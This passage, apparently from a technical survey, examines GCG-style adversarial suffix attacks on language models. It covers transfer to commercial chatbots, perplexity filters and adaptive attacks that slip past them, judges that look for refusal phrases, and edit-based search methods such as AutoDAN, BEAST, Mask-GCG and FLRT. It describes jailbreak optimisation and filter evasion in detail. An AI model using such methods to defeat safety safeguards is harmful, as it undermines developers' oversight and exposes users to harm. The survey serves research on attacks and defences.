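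### Transfer to the chatbots of 2023

To attack commercial chatbots, whose weights are secret, Zou and colleagues relied on transfer from open models. They ran two searches on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new requests, with these success rates in per cent:

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
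|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the above suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row gives the attacker several tries at each request, so it measures what a persistent attacker could achieve, not how often one prompt works. For PaLM 2, a Google model, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, which made success more likely. The text of their paper gives totals of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which differ slightly from those in its table.

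The joined suffix worked very well on GPT-3.5 but less well than a single suffix on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the long string and returned a request for clarification.

Zou and colleagues warned against concluding from these numbers that newer models were more robust. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and its copies. Claude's chat interface also seemed to block some requests with a filter before the model saw them.

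In the search on four models, the loss fell steeply over the first half of the run and then levelled off. Transfer to the commercial models improved in the first half but declined in the second, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the open models. Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so an earlier suffix from the same run may have transferred better than the table shows.

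These figures are historical, because the developers have since replaced every model in the table. Zou and colleagues told the developers about the attack before publishing it.

### Later tests of plain GCG

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) repeated the experiment on 100 requests under fixed conditions, using GCG's default settings and one suffix per request. GCG succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna-13B but only 3% of those to Llama-2-7B. The Vicuna suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 on 47% of requests and to GPT-4 on 4%. Chao and colleagues attribute the lower rates mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. OpenAI had also updated both models since Zou and colleagues' tests.

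*Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports a success rate of about 40% for GCG on Llama-2-7B, as judged by a language model, and about 35% when the search placed its tokens before the request instead of after it. Three groups have now measured 56%, 3% and about 40% for the same attack on the same model. A single success rate for GCG means little without the requests, settings and judge used to measure it.

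Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GCG on newer models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* and found that it succeeded less often on larger ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. GCG succeeded more often on requests for harmful code, at 63.4% on Llama-3.2-1B and 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B.

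Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models differ in developer and safety training too. The searches were also small, each testing 20,000 candidates (100 per step for 200 steps), less than a tenth of the 256,000 in the original attack. The 4% result shows that GCG seldom breaks GPT-OSS-20B in a search this small, but a full-size search might do better.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to hide instructions in emails and other data that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The test checks whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction, so it needs no judge of harmful text. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for TAP, a method in which another language model writes and revises the attack. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to the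 instability of GCG's search with a reasonable amount of compute. The attacks they developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. These results concern an agent's obedience to planted instructions, not refusals, but they are consistent with other tests showing that transfer to leading models has become much harder since 2023.

### Gibberish and perplexity filters

GCG's loss depends only on the probability of the target opening, so the search does not favour readable suffixes. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts in 50 hours on one data-centre GPU, then measured their perplexity under GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. A few scored below 18, but these still ended in the row of exclamation marks from which the search starts, and Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as real attacks. All the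 others scored above 200.

However, some ordinary prompts also have very high perplexity, so a simple threshold would block them along with the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts and found some with ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were very short, and others contained computer code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

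GCG prompts are longer than most of these oddities, because each contains a full request as well as a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. To compare it with a simple threshold, they used the F₂ score,

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks and R is the share of attacks that the filter flags. The formula gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms. The best simple threshold scored 87.2% and the classifier 94.2%. In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand, since those read like normal text.

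A filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt can also miss an adversarial suffix when the rest of the prompt is long. Suppose an ordinary message of 200 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 3,000. The overall perplexity rises only to a little over 31. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches of text separately and flagging the prompt if any of them scores too high.

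In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five open models, with ten-token windows for the windowed filter. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain AdvBench request. The simple filter let through at most 1% of GCG's prompts on any model, and the windowed filter caught essentially all GCG prompts.

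Averaged over the five models, the simple filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. For Vicuna, the rates were 11.1% and 14.8%. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, a filter with a 6.3% false-alarm rate would flag about 630 ordinary messages for every attack it caught. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting so many users untenable, but thought a filter could still be useful for sending suspicious prompts to other checks.

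They also gave the attacker a chance to adapt by adding perplexity to the loss:

L_total = (1 − α) L_target + α L_perplexity.

With α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. GCG struggled to meet both goals at once. As α rose further, the attack soon became less effective than the request with no suffix. Suffix length, which GCG fixes in advance, also mattered. At α = 0.1, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 34% for 5 tokens and 32% for 20, and they also passed the windowed filter most often.

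Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against GCG and PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes the prompts. The filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 80% to 3% and on GPT-3.5 from 47% to zero, but PAIR succeeded on Vicuna 69% of the time with or without it. Jain and colleagues had cautioned that better text optimisers might appear. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that optimised suffixes could be fluent enough to match the perplexity of ordinary prompts, though some still produced spikes in a windowed filter.

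### A low loss without a jailbreak

A model that produces the target opening may still finish harmlessly, as Gemma did in a run described by Geisler and colleagues. Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-2 and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, can also produce the opening and then refuse, so an attack can fail even when its loss is close to zero.

Shortcuts that copy the target into the prompt were especially prone to such reversals on Llama-2. They lower the loss so quickly that the search has little left to gain and may never reach a suffix that changes how the model treats the request. FLRT addresses this partly by optimizing the prompt to make the model imitate a copy of itself that complies.

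The loss can also be high for reasons unrelated to refusal. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-3-8B gave "Here" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ as its first word, and "Sure" a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. These words contribute about 12.4 and 32.5 to the loss, respectively. An attacker who requires "Sure" therefore makes the search overcome about 20 extra points of loss, although an answer that began with "Here" would be just as useful.

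The total loss for a universal suffix may not show which requests still fail. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breadth Beats Depth* that averaging the loss puts too much emphasis on requests that are easy to jailbreak. Suppose the loss is 0.6 for pancakes and 3.0 for omelettes. At 0.6, the pancake opening already has a probability of about 55%, enough for greedy decoding to produce it. GCG still chooses a swap that lowers the pancake loss by 0.5 over one that lowers the omelette loss by 0.4, so it can keep improving a request that already works while the model still refuses the other.

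### Judges that look for refusal phrases

If the loss doesn't show whether an attack worked, someone has to read the answers, which number in the thousands in a large experiment. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), early studies, including the one that introduced GCG, used a shortcut and counted an answer as a success unless it began with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". This test particularly favors GCG, because an answer that begins with the target opening passes whatever follows.

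Chao and colleagues compared a string-matching judge of this kind with five language-model judges on 300 answers that three experts had labelled. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts' majority label, how many failed attacks it counted as successes, and how many real successes it missed.

| Judge | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
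| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The 64.2% false positive rate probably overstates the problem in real attack experiments. The percentages imply that the string-matching judge wrongly counted 122 of 190 harmless answers as jailbreaks. But 100 of the 300 examples used harmless questions, and the judge counts a helpful answer to one of these as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal. In an attack experiment, the model should refuse every request.

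Other comparisons still show that keyword judges greatly overcount successful jailbreaks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a keyword judge agreed with human experts 62.0% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 53.2%. A GPT-4 judge agreed with them 92.0% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. In *PandaGuard* (2025), the refusal-phrase judge gave higher success rates than language-model judges across all the attacks and defences. Its agreement with them was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.071 to 0.126 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

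Tan and colleagues measured the effect on GCG. When they checked responses for refusal phrases, GCG's success rate on AdvBench was 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 68.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. When GPT-4o judged the same attacks, the rates were 62.6% and 39.9%. They did not use the phrase test for GPT-OSS-20B because the model's written reasoning rarely contained standard refusals, even when it was not complying.

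Some researchers still use the method because it is free and always gives the same result. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) mainly uses a list of 30 refusal phrases to judge about 215,000 answers, and checks its conclusions with a language model.

Language-model judges make mistakes too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, finds that they rely too heavily on surface cues such as "sure", the word GCG usually targets. Mu compared six modern judges on 400 answers, some of them produced by GCG. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 5.8%, though JADES's developers had built the dataset.

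Mu's second dataset left out plain refusals, leaving only the harder cases. JailbreakBench's judging method still matched human judgments on 85.5% of them. But only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successes were real successes, because most attacks in the set had failed and even a modest error rate produced many false successes.

Even leading models can disagree widely about whether an answer is harmful. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five leading models judged the same 6,840 attack attempts. Four rated between 58.3% and 66.5% of the answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. The study counts an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five models agree that the answer is harmful.

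A strict judge can instead undercount successful jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judge against human judgments and found that false positives were rare, but the judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. A low success rate from such a judge can make a model look safer than it is.

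## Why replacing tokens at a fixed length may hold the search back

GCG can replace any token in its suffix, but it cannot change the suffix's length or shift a phrase to make room for another. If a suffix would improve with one extra token near the front, a search limited to swaps has to rewrite everything after that token, one position at a time. A search that can also insert and delete tokens can make the same change in one or two steps. This is the main argument for edit-based search. The advantage is easy to demonstrate with strings of letters, but it is much harder to show that it matters in a real attack.

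### Three sets of moves

Thompson and Sklar describe GCG and its relatives as versions of the same loop: take the best text so far, change one token to produce candidates, measure each candidate's loss, keep the best and repeat. The attacks differ in which changes they allow.

| Moves | Attacks | Possible results of one step from "a b c d" |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | GCG | a b x d |
| Append | AutoDAN, BEAST | a b c d x |
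| Swap, insert and delete | FLRT | a b x d, a x b c d, a c d |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, gave up the fixed-length string because they wanted attacks that read like ordinary text. Changing one pixel hardly alters a picture, they argue, but changing an early word can alter the meaning of a whole sentence. AutoDAN therefore writes its suffix from left to right, as a language model does, and never returns to a token it has finished. (An unrelated attack with the same name evolves handwritten prompts.)

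To choose the next token, AutoDAN puts a provisional token at the end of the text and computes the one-hot gradient at that position. It then shortlists the tokens v with the highest values of

w₁ · (gradient estimate of how much v raises log p(target)) + log p(v | text so far).

The first term favours tokens that make the target opening more likely, and the second favours tokens that read naturally. With the first term alone, the shortlist contained almost nothing readable. AutoDAN then runs the model with each shortlisted token and rescores the token using the exact log probability of the target, weighted by w₂. It picks a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen, and repeats the process at the same position until the top choice stops changing.

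Adding log probabilities automatically adjusts the balance between the two goals. Suppose the weighted target term varies by 3 between candidates. After "the", dozens of words fit almost equally well, so the target term determines the choice. But readability determines it after "once upon a", where the log probability of "time" may be 8 higher than that of the next candidate.

BEAST, which Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, introduced, also only appends, but it uses no gradients and keeps several unfinished suffixes at once. It works as follows:

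1. Sample k₁ different first tokens from the target model's own predictions of what comes after the request. These are the beam.
2. For each of the k₁ strings in the beam, sample k₂ possible next tokens from the model's predictions. This gives k₁ × k₂ candidates, each one token longer.
3. Measure how likely each candidate makes the target opening.
4. Keep the best k₁ candidates as the new beam, and go back to the second step until the suffix is long enough.

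With k₁ = k₂ = 2, suppose the beam holds "a" and "b". The candidates "a c", "a d", "b e" and "b f" have losses of 4.1, 3.2, 3.5 and 5.0, so BEAST keeps the two with the lowest losses, "a d" and "b e". If "b e" had a loss of 4.5 instead, BEAST would keep "a d" and "a c", and no later step could return to a prompt that begins with "b".

Sampling from the model's predictions keeps the text fairly readable, and larger values of k₁ and k₂ make the search slower but more thorough. As Cardoso and colleagues point out, one forward pass both scores a candidate and supplies the predictions for its next token. A 40-token suffix with k₁ = k₂ = 15 would need about 8,800 candidates, 3% of the number in a full GCG run.

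Sadasivan and colleagues gave each method one minute per request on a single GPU. BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 46% for its best rival. But they used a lenient judge, which sampled five answers and looked for refusal phrases. Thompson and Sklar list much lower success rates on Llama-2-7B: 12% for BEAST and 31% for AutoDAN, against 56% for GCG. Those figures are only roughly comparable, because researchers used different judges and because AutoDAN and BEAST, unlike GCG, had to keep their text readable.

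Appending leaves earlier tokens unchanged, so it preserves phrases that already work but can't repair ones that don't. If the third token turns out to be a poor choice once the tenth is in place, AutoDAN can't replace it, and BEAST can recover only if another string in the beam has a better token there.

### A worked example with letters

Suppose each letter is a token, the current suffix is "a b c d e f", and "x a b c d e" would be a better suffix. Edits can make this change in two steps, by inserting "x" at the front to get "x a b c d e f" and then deleting "f".

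With swaps it takes six, because the two strings differ at every position. Suppose the phrase "c d e" already helps the attack wherever it appears in the suffix. The table shows two orders in which a search could make the six swaps.

| Swaps made | From left to right | Is "c d e" intact? | From right to left | Is "c d e" intact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a b c d e f | yes | a b c d e f | yes |
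| 1 | x b c d e f | yes | a b c d e e | yes |
| 2 | x a c d e f | yes | a b c d d e | no |
| 3 | x a b d e f | no | a b c c d e | yes |
| 4 | x a b c e f | no | a b b c d e | yes |
| 5 | x a b c d f | no | a a b c d e | yes |
| 6 | x a b c d e | yes | x a b c d e | yes |

Making the swaps from left to right breaks the phrase for three steps in a row. Going from right to left does less damage, because each intermediate string only repeats one letter, but no order of these six swaps avoids a break. In general, moving a phrase of m different tokens by one place leaves it broken for at least m − 2 steps, which is one step for a three-token phrase and eight for a ten-token phrase.

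Each broken string probably has a higher loss than the one before it, so GCG would usually choose another swap instead of starting this sequence. The suffix is at a local minimum for swaps, since no single replacement improves it, even though a much better suffix is two edits away.

The example assumes that a phrase keeps its effect when it moves and that the first edit lowers the loss by itself. If "x a b c d e f" has a higher loss than "a b c d e f", an edit-based search also faces a barrier, although a lower one.

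### How many more options edits give

For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the strings one move away are:

| Move | Calculation | Strings |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 20 × 32,000 | about 640,000 |
| Insert | 21 × 32,000 | about 672,000 |
| Delete | 20 × 1 | 20 |

There are 21 places for an insertion because a new token can also go before the first token or after the last. Allowing insertions and deletions as well as replacements roughly doubles the options at each step, to about 1.3 million. Only 20 of these are deletions, so a search could test every deletion at every step by adding 20 candidates to GCG's usual batch of 512, an increase of about 4%.

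If edits help, it is because they keep most of the existing text in order, which makes the resulting strings more likely than average to be good. Edits add few options compared with swaps. Two swaps can produce about 190 × 32,000² ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ different strings of the same length. One deletion followed by one insertion can produce at most 20 × 20 × 32,000 = 12.8 million, fewer than one for every 15,000 that two swaps can produce.

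### The case for swaps

Token swaps can turn any suffix into any other of the same length. A 20-token suffix needs at most 20 swaps, so fixing the length at 20 doesn't rule out any 20-token solution. The disagreement is over how easily the search can find a sequence of swaps that leads to one.

GCG can also escape a local minimum, because it sometimes accepts a worse suffix and so can pass through a broken string like those in the table. But it accepts a worse suffix only when all 512 candidates are worse, and the least bad of them may not lead to a better suffix later. To shift a long phrase, it would have to pick the right loss-increasing swap several times in a row.

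*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports GCG runs that kept iterating without lowering the loss or finding a successful suffix. The paper's attack, Checkpoint-GCG, works through successive saved versions of a model, starting each search from the suffix found on the previous version. It stops searching on a version if the best loss has barely changed over 250 steps. These stalls show that swapping tokens can stop producing improvements, but not that inserting one would have helped. A new starting point or a larger batch might have worked as well.

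A fixed-length suffix can also have spare room. While some of GCG's starting exclamation marks remain, the search can add a token by overwriting one. It can come close to deleting an unhelpful token by swapping it for one that does little. The spare room is gone once every position holds a useful token.

Insertions also have a practical disadvantage. GCG's gradient doesn't cover them, because a gap between two tokens has no embedding. HotFlip estimates an insertion as a sum of replacements, but that would work badly here. An insertion at the front of a 20-token suffix changes every position, and the sum of 20 rough estimates would be very unreliable.

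The search could adapt AutoDAN's provisional token by placing a filler token in each of the 21 gaps in turn and computing the gradient there. This would add the equivalent of about 63 forward passes to GCG's 512, a manageable increase of 12%, though each estimate would depend on the filler. BEAST avoids gradients by using a language model's predictions to choose tokens that fit, and FLRT uses the same method to propose both swaps and insertions.

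The search has to test its edits, however it proposes them. If it keeps a batch of 512 and gives half of it to insertions and deletions, only 256 places remain for swaps. The chance of testing at least one of the top 1% of shortlisted swaps then falls from over 99% to about 92%. This drop is small at any one step but recurs throughout the run, and the insertions and deletions have to help the search more than the drop hurts it. Insertions also make the text longer, so every later forward pass takes slightly more compute.

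### Does a longer attack work better?

A search that can insert tokens can lengthen the prompt, which is an advantage if longer attacks are stronger. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many input tokens an attacker needs to control a given number of output tokens. His idea was that dictating more of the output requires control over more of the input.

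In one experiment, Fort took random 40-token texts and tried to make Pythia-70M, a very small model, continue them with randomly chosen tokens. He replaced the tokens of each text from left to right, starting with the first, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. To force one chosen token half of the time, he had to replace about 12 tokens. Forcing two required about 17 and forcing four about 33, so each output token beyond the first required roughly eight input tokens.

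Fort had far more control over the output when changing the model's activations directly, but that control still grew in proportion to length. In Pythia-1.4B, changing the activations of a single input token was enough to determine more than 100 output tokens.

At Fort's ratio of eight suffix tokens per forced token, a 20-token suffix could force only two or three random tokens. GCG did far better on Vicuna, where 20 tokens were usually enough to force a whole sentence. Sentences are much easier to force than random tokens because, once a sentence has begun, the model already assigns high probability to most of the rest. Fort's ratio therefore doesn't apply to jailbreaks, though the general trend may. Fort also kept the length fixed during each search, so the experiment tests the effect of length, not of edits.

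To test how prompt length affects the loss on a jailbreak objective, Thompson and Sklar started FLRT from prompts of different lengths, let each grow or shrink by no more than 10%, and ran the search until the loss stopped falling. Over five runs at each length, longer prompts levelled off at lower average losses.

Part of that gain may be unrelated to jailbreaking, because the loss also rewarded fluency, averaged over the whole message, including the request. Suppose a 15-token request contributes 5 per token and the attack text contributes 2 per token. The average is 3.5 with 15 attack tokens and about 2.3 with 150, although the longer text is no more fluent and may be no better at jailbreaking. The experiment also allowed insertions and deletions at every length, so it did not test a search that only swaps tokens.

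Other results suggest the opposite. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked Gemma-7B with random search, which uses no gradients. With 1,000 iterations, a 25-token suffix worked best. Longer suffixes made "Sure" less likely as the first word of the reply and lowered the success rate. Extra tokens give the attacker more to work with, but they also make the space harder to search.

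The two findings are consistent if long attacks can reach a lower loss but need more steps to do so. Thompson and Sklar waited for the loss to level off, while Andriushchenko and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of iterations.

Longer universal suffixes can also work less well. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* describes a search for one suffix that would make a hardened version of Llama-3-8B obey planted instructions. Lengthening the suffix from 20 tokens to 25 reduced its success rate on new examples to 64.1%, and at 30 tokens the rate fell to 45.5%. The longer suffixes may have overfitted the training examples.

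The best length therefore seems to depend on the model, the compute available and the number of requests a suffix has to cover, so fixing it before the search starts is risky. But an attacker with enough compute could run GCG at 10, 20 and 40 tokens and keep the best result, without needing insertions.

### Does it matter where the tokens go?

The end of the message is only one place to put adversarial tokens. *Beyond Suffixes* compares GCG runs that placed them before the request with runs that placed them after it, on 100 requests per model:

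| Model | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position always wins. The gap is large on Mistral, where the usual suffix does better, and moderate on Qwen, where it does worse.

The same experiments also moved finished suffixes to the front of the request. Suffixes found on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests when they stayed at the end, and for 73% when success in either position counted. The attacker gets two tries in the second figure, and Vicuna is easy to jailbreak. Even so, this somewhat supports the assumption in the letter example, because it shows that a string can keep working after a move much larger than one place.

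In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also tested positions inside the request. "How to make pancakes" has five slots: one at each end and three between words. For each of 50 harmful requests, they put five adversarial tokens into one slot at a time and ran GCG on Llama-2-7B for 100 steps. The slot at the end never had the lowest loss.

This is weaker evidence against suffixes than it seems, because the end slot was compared with every other slot at once. If each request had 15 equally good slots, any one of them would come out best in only about three of 50 requests, and there would be about a 3% chance that it never did. So the end is probably not an especially good place for five tokens, but it could still be close to average.

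In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues scattered 20 tokens over random slots and ran the full 500 steps. They report that successful runs with scattered tokens reached a lower loss than ordinary GCG, but this comparison leaves out the failed runs, which makes scattering look better than it is.

SlotGCG chooses slots for its adversarial tokens by putting a probe token in every slot and measuring how much attention each probe receives from the template tokens just before the model's answer. Slots that receive more attention get more of the 20 adversarial tokens. This step takes about 200 milliseconds, and success rates rose by 14% on average across several GCG-type attacks.

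SlotGCG inserts tokens between the words of a request, but it chooses the slots once, before the optimisation begins, and then only swaps the tokens in them. It is therefore not edit-based search in the sense used here.

FLRT can place text on both sides of a request. Thompson and Sklar used it to find one universal prompt with a very long passage before the request and a shorter one after it. The full prompt worked on 90% of new requests to Llama-2. It worked on 43% without the first passage and 1% without the second. This prompt therefore depended heavily on the text after the request, but the search optimised the two passages together, so the test can't show how well either could have worked if optimised alone.

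### The closest tests of insertion and deletion

A direct test would run the same search twice with the same loss and compute, allowing insertions and deletions only in the second run. The experiments on length and position don't do this. Mask-GCG and the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack come closer, because each changes the suffix's length during a run.

Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, added deletion to GCG. Each suffix token gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales its embedding, so a value near 0 almost removes the token from the model's view. The search minimises

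L_total = L_attack + λ · (average mask value),

where λ sets the strength of the pressure to remove tokens. A token that matters to the attack keeps a high value because lowering it would raise L_attack. When a token's value falls below a threshold, the algorithm deletes the token, and if the loss then rises, it restores it.

Mu and colleagues tested this on 50 requests to each of three models, with 250 steps per run. On average, Mask-GCG deleted only 4.1% of the tokens from 20-token suffixes (less than one token) and 7.5% from 30-token ones (just over two). The largest reduction was from 30 tokens to 18. The average success rate stayed at 77% for 20 tokens and fell from 81% to 78% for 30, a change within the margin of error.

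GCG's suffixes therefore contain few unnecessary tokens, and removing them doesn't make the attack more successful. This is evidence that deletion isn't useful by itself. But in the letter example, deletion was useful because it followed an insertion, and Mask-GCG cannot insert tokens.

Mask-GCG was also about 17% faster than GCG, but shorter suffixes can't be the main reason. With 30-token suffixes, it deleted about a tenth of the tokens on both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, yet it saved 36% of the time on the 7B model and only 5% on the 13B model.

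The *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes length in the other direction. It starts with a very short suffix and, if the attack keeps failing after other adjustments, adds randomly chosen tokens to those it has already optimised. It never removes tokens. Xiu and colleagues ran it without a limit on 40 open models until it had succeeded on all 100 test requests for each. The final suffixes averaged 7.34 tokens. Models that were harder to attack tended to need longer suffixes. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose from 3.2 tokens for the smallest model to 21.5 for the largest.

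With a limit of 300 iterations on four models, the attack succeeded on 98.8% of requests, compared with 25.5% for GCG with a fixed 20 tokens. But the length rule is only one of many differences between them. The attack replaces the fixed target opening with harmful answers sampled from the model itself, and picks a new one as the search goes on. Its standard version also optimises continuous vectors rather than testing token swaps. On Llama-3-8B its suffixes averaged 3.16 tokens, so its advantage on that model did not come from using longer suffixes than GCG. The better targets probably account for much of the gain.

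Benchmarks have not settled whether a fixed length holds the search back. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published attacks at equal compute and ranks BEAST near the bottom, but it gives every method the same fixed suffix length and switches off Mask-GCG's deletions to do so.

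## July 2024: how FLRT works

FLRT stands for Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming, where redteaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Thompson and Sklar, of Confirm Labs, designed it to break models that resist GCG, using text ordinary enough to pass a perplexity filter. FLRT changes the search so that it can lengthen and shorten the text, and changes the loss to favor text that makes the target model imitate a copy of itself that doesn't refuse.

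Six months earlier, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) had introduced EPO, a search algorithm much closer to GCG. EPO looks for readable text that strongly activates a chosen part of a model, or that makes a chosen word such as "dog" the most likely next token. Like GCG, it swaps tokens at a fixed length and uses gradients to shortlist the swaps, but it also scores fluency and works on several prompts at once. With a single prompt and no fluency score, EPO is GCG. The paper notes that EPO does not require a fixed length. FLRT lets the length vary and does not use gradients.

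### The four moves

At each step, FLRT takes its best string so far and produces 16 candidates from it, each with one random change:

- Delete removes the token at a random position.
- Insert puts a new token at a random position.
- Swap replaces the token at a random position.
- Append adds a new token at the end.

The probability of each move can change during a run. In Thompson and Sklar's search for a universal prompt, each candidate in the first 500 steps had a 1/2 chance of being an append and a 1/6 chance of being each of the other three moves. After that, appends stopped and the other three moves became equally likely. For single requests, they used a more complicated schedule that began with 150 steps of only insertions. They don't recommend this schedule because simpler ones, or none, seemed to work as well.

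If deletions, swaps and insertions are equally likely, about five of the 16 candidates are deletions. That is far more than their share of all possible edits, so FLRT can try most of the deletions of a short string within several steps, but it tests only a tiny sample of the swaps and insertions.

FLRT can control the text's length by disabling deletion below a minimum and insertion above a maximum. The universal search set these limits at 200 and 250 tokens. It started from an empty string or a single token and could add at most one token per step, so it made no deletions for roughly the first 200 steps.

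GCG can't start from an empty string because it needs all its positions from the beginning. Thompson and Sklar say its usual row of exclamation marks is a poor start for FLRT. When FLRT started from long strings of random tokens, patches of English, French and Japanese formed and spread, because each edit only had to suit the words around it. Starting from nothing, or from text that a person had written, avoided this. So insertion helps with fluency by letting the text grow from a readable beginning, which has little to do with escaping local minima.

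FLRT can edit text before the request as well as after it. It stores the text as ordinary characters and tokenizes it again for each model, because an attack may target several models with different tokenizers. GCG implementations such as nanoGCG discard a candidate if converting its tokens to text and back would change them. FLRT doesn't need to keep the token count fixed, so it can score the string using whatever tokens the model's tokenizer produces.

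### Where the new tokens come from

For an insertion, swap or append, FLRT uses a language model to predict the next token at the chosen position. It samples 64 different tokens from these predictions (32 in some experiments) and picks one of them with equal probability. BEAST also samples its tokens from a model, but can only append them.

Because FLRT picks among the 64 tokens with equal probability, its proposals are much more varied than the model's own writing. After "once upon a", a model may give "time" a probability of 99%. "Time" will almost certainly be among the 64 tokens, but FLRT has only a 1 in 64 chance of picking it. The other 63 tokens have much lower probabilities under the model, so most proposals fit the preceding text only loosely. When FLRT inserts a token into the middle of a sentence, the model predicts it from the preceding text alone, so it may not fit the words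 that follow.

FLRT proposes tokens without any information about whether they will help the attack, whereas GCG's gradient gives a rough indication. FLRT therefore makes progress on the attack only by measuring the candidates' exact losses and keeping those with low loss. Thompson and Sklar chose this method of proposing tokens because it favours text to which the model assigns high probability.

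FLRT also tests far fewer candidates per step than GCG, 16 compared with 512. A graphics processor tests the most candidates per second when each batch fills its memory, but Thompson and Sklar often used smaller batches because they found that two steps with a few candidates each lowered the loss faster than one step with many, especially early in a run.

### The buffer

Small batches often contain no improvement. If 1% of possible edits would lower the loss, a batch of 512 includes at least one of them 99% of the time, but a batch of 16 only 15% of the time. If FLRT always moved to the best candidate in its batch, as GCG does, it would move to a worse string at most steps.

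FLRT keeps a buffer of the best strings found so far, as Hayase and colleagues had done, and starts each step from the best one. Thompson and Sklar report that this kept the loss from rising when every replacement tried in a step was poor.

Hayase and colleagues had added the buffer mainly to save money. They were attacking OpenAI models through a paid interface and had to work out the loss one target token at a time. Each token can only add to the loss, so once a candidate's running total exceeded the loss of the worst string in the buffer, the candidate could not enter and they could stop paying to evaluate it. This cut the attack's cost by about 30%.

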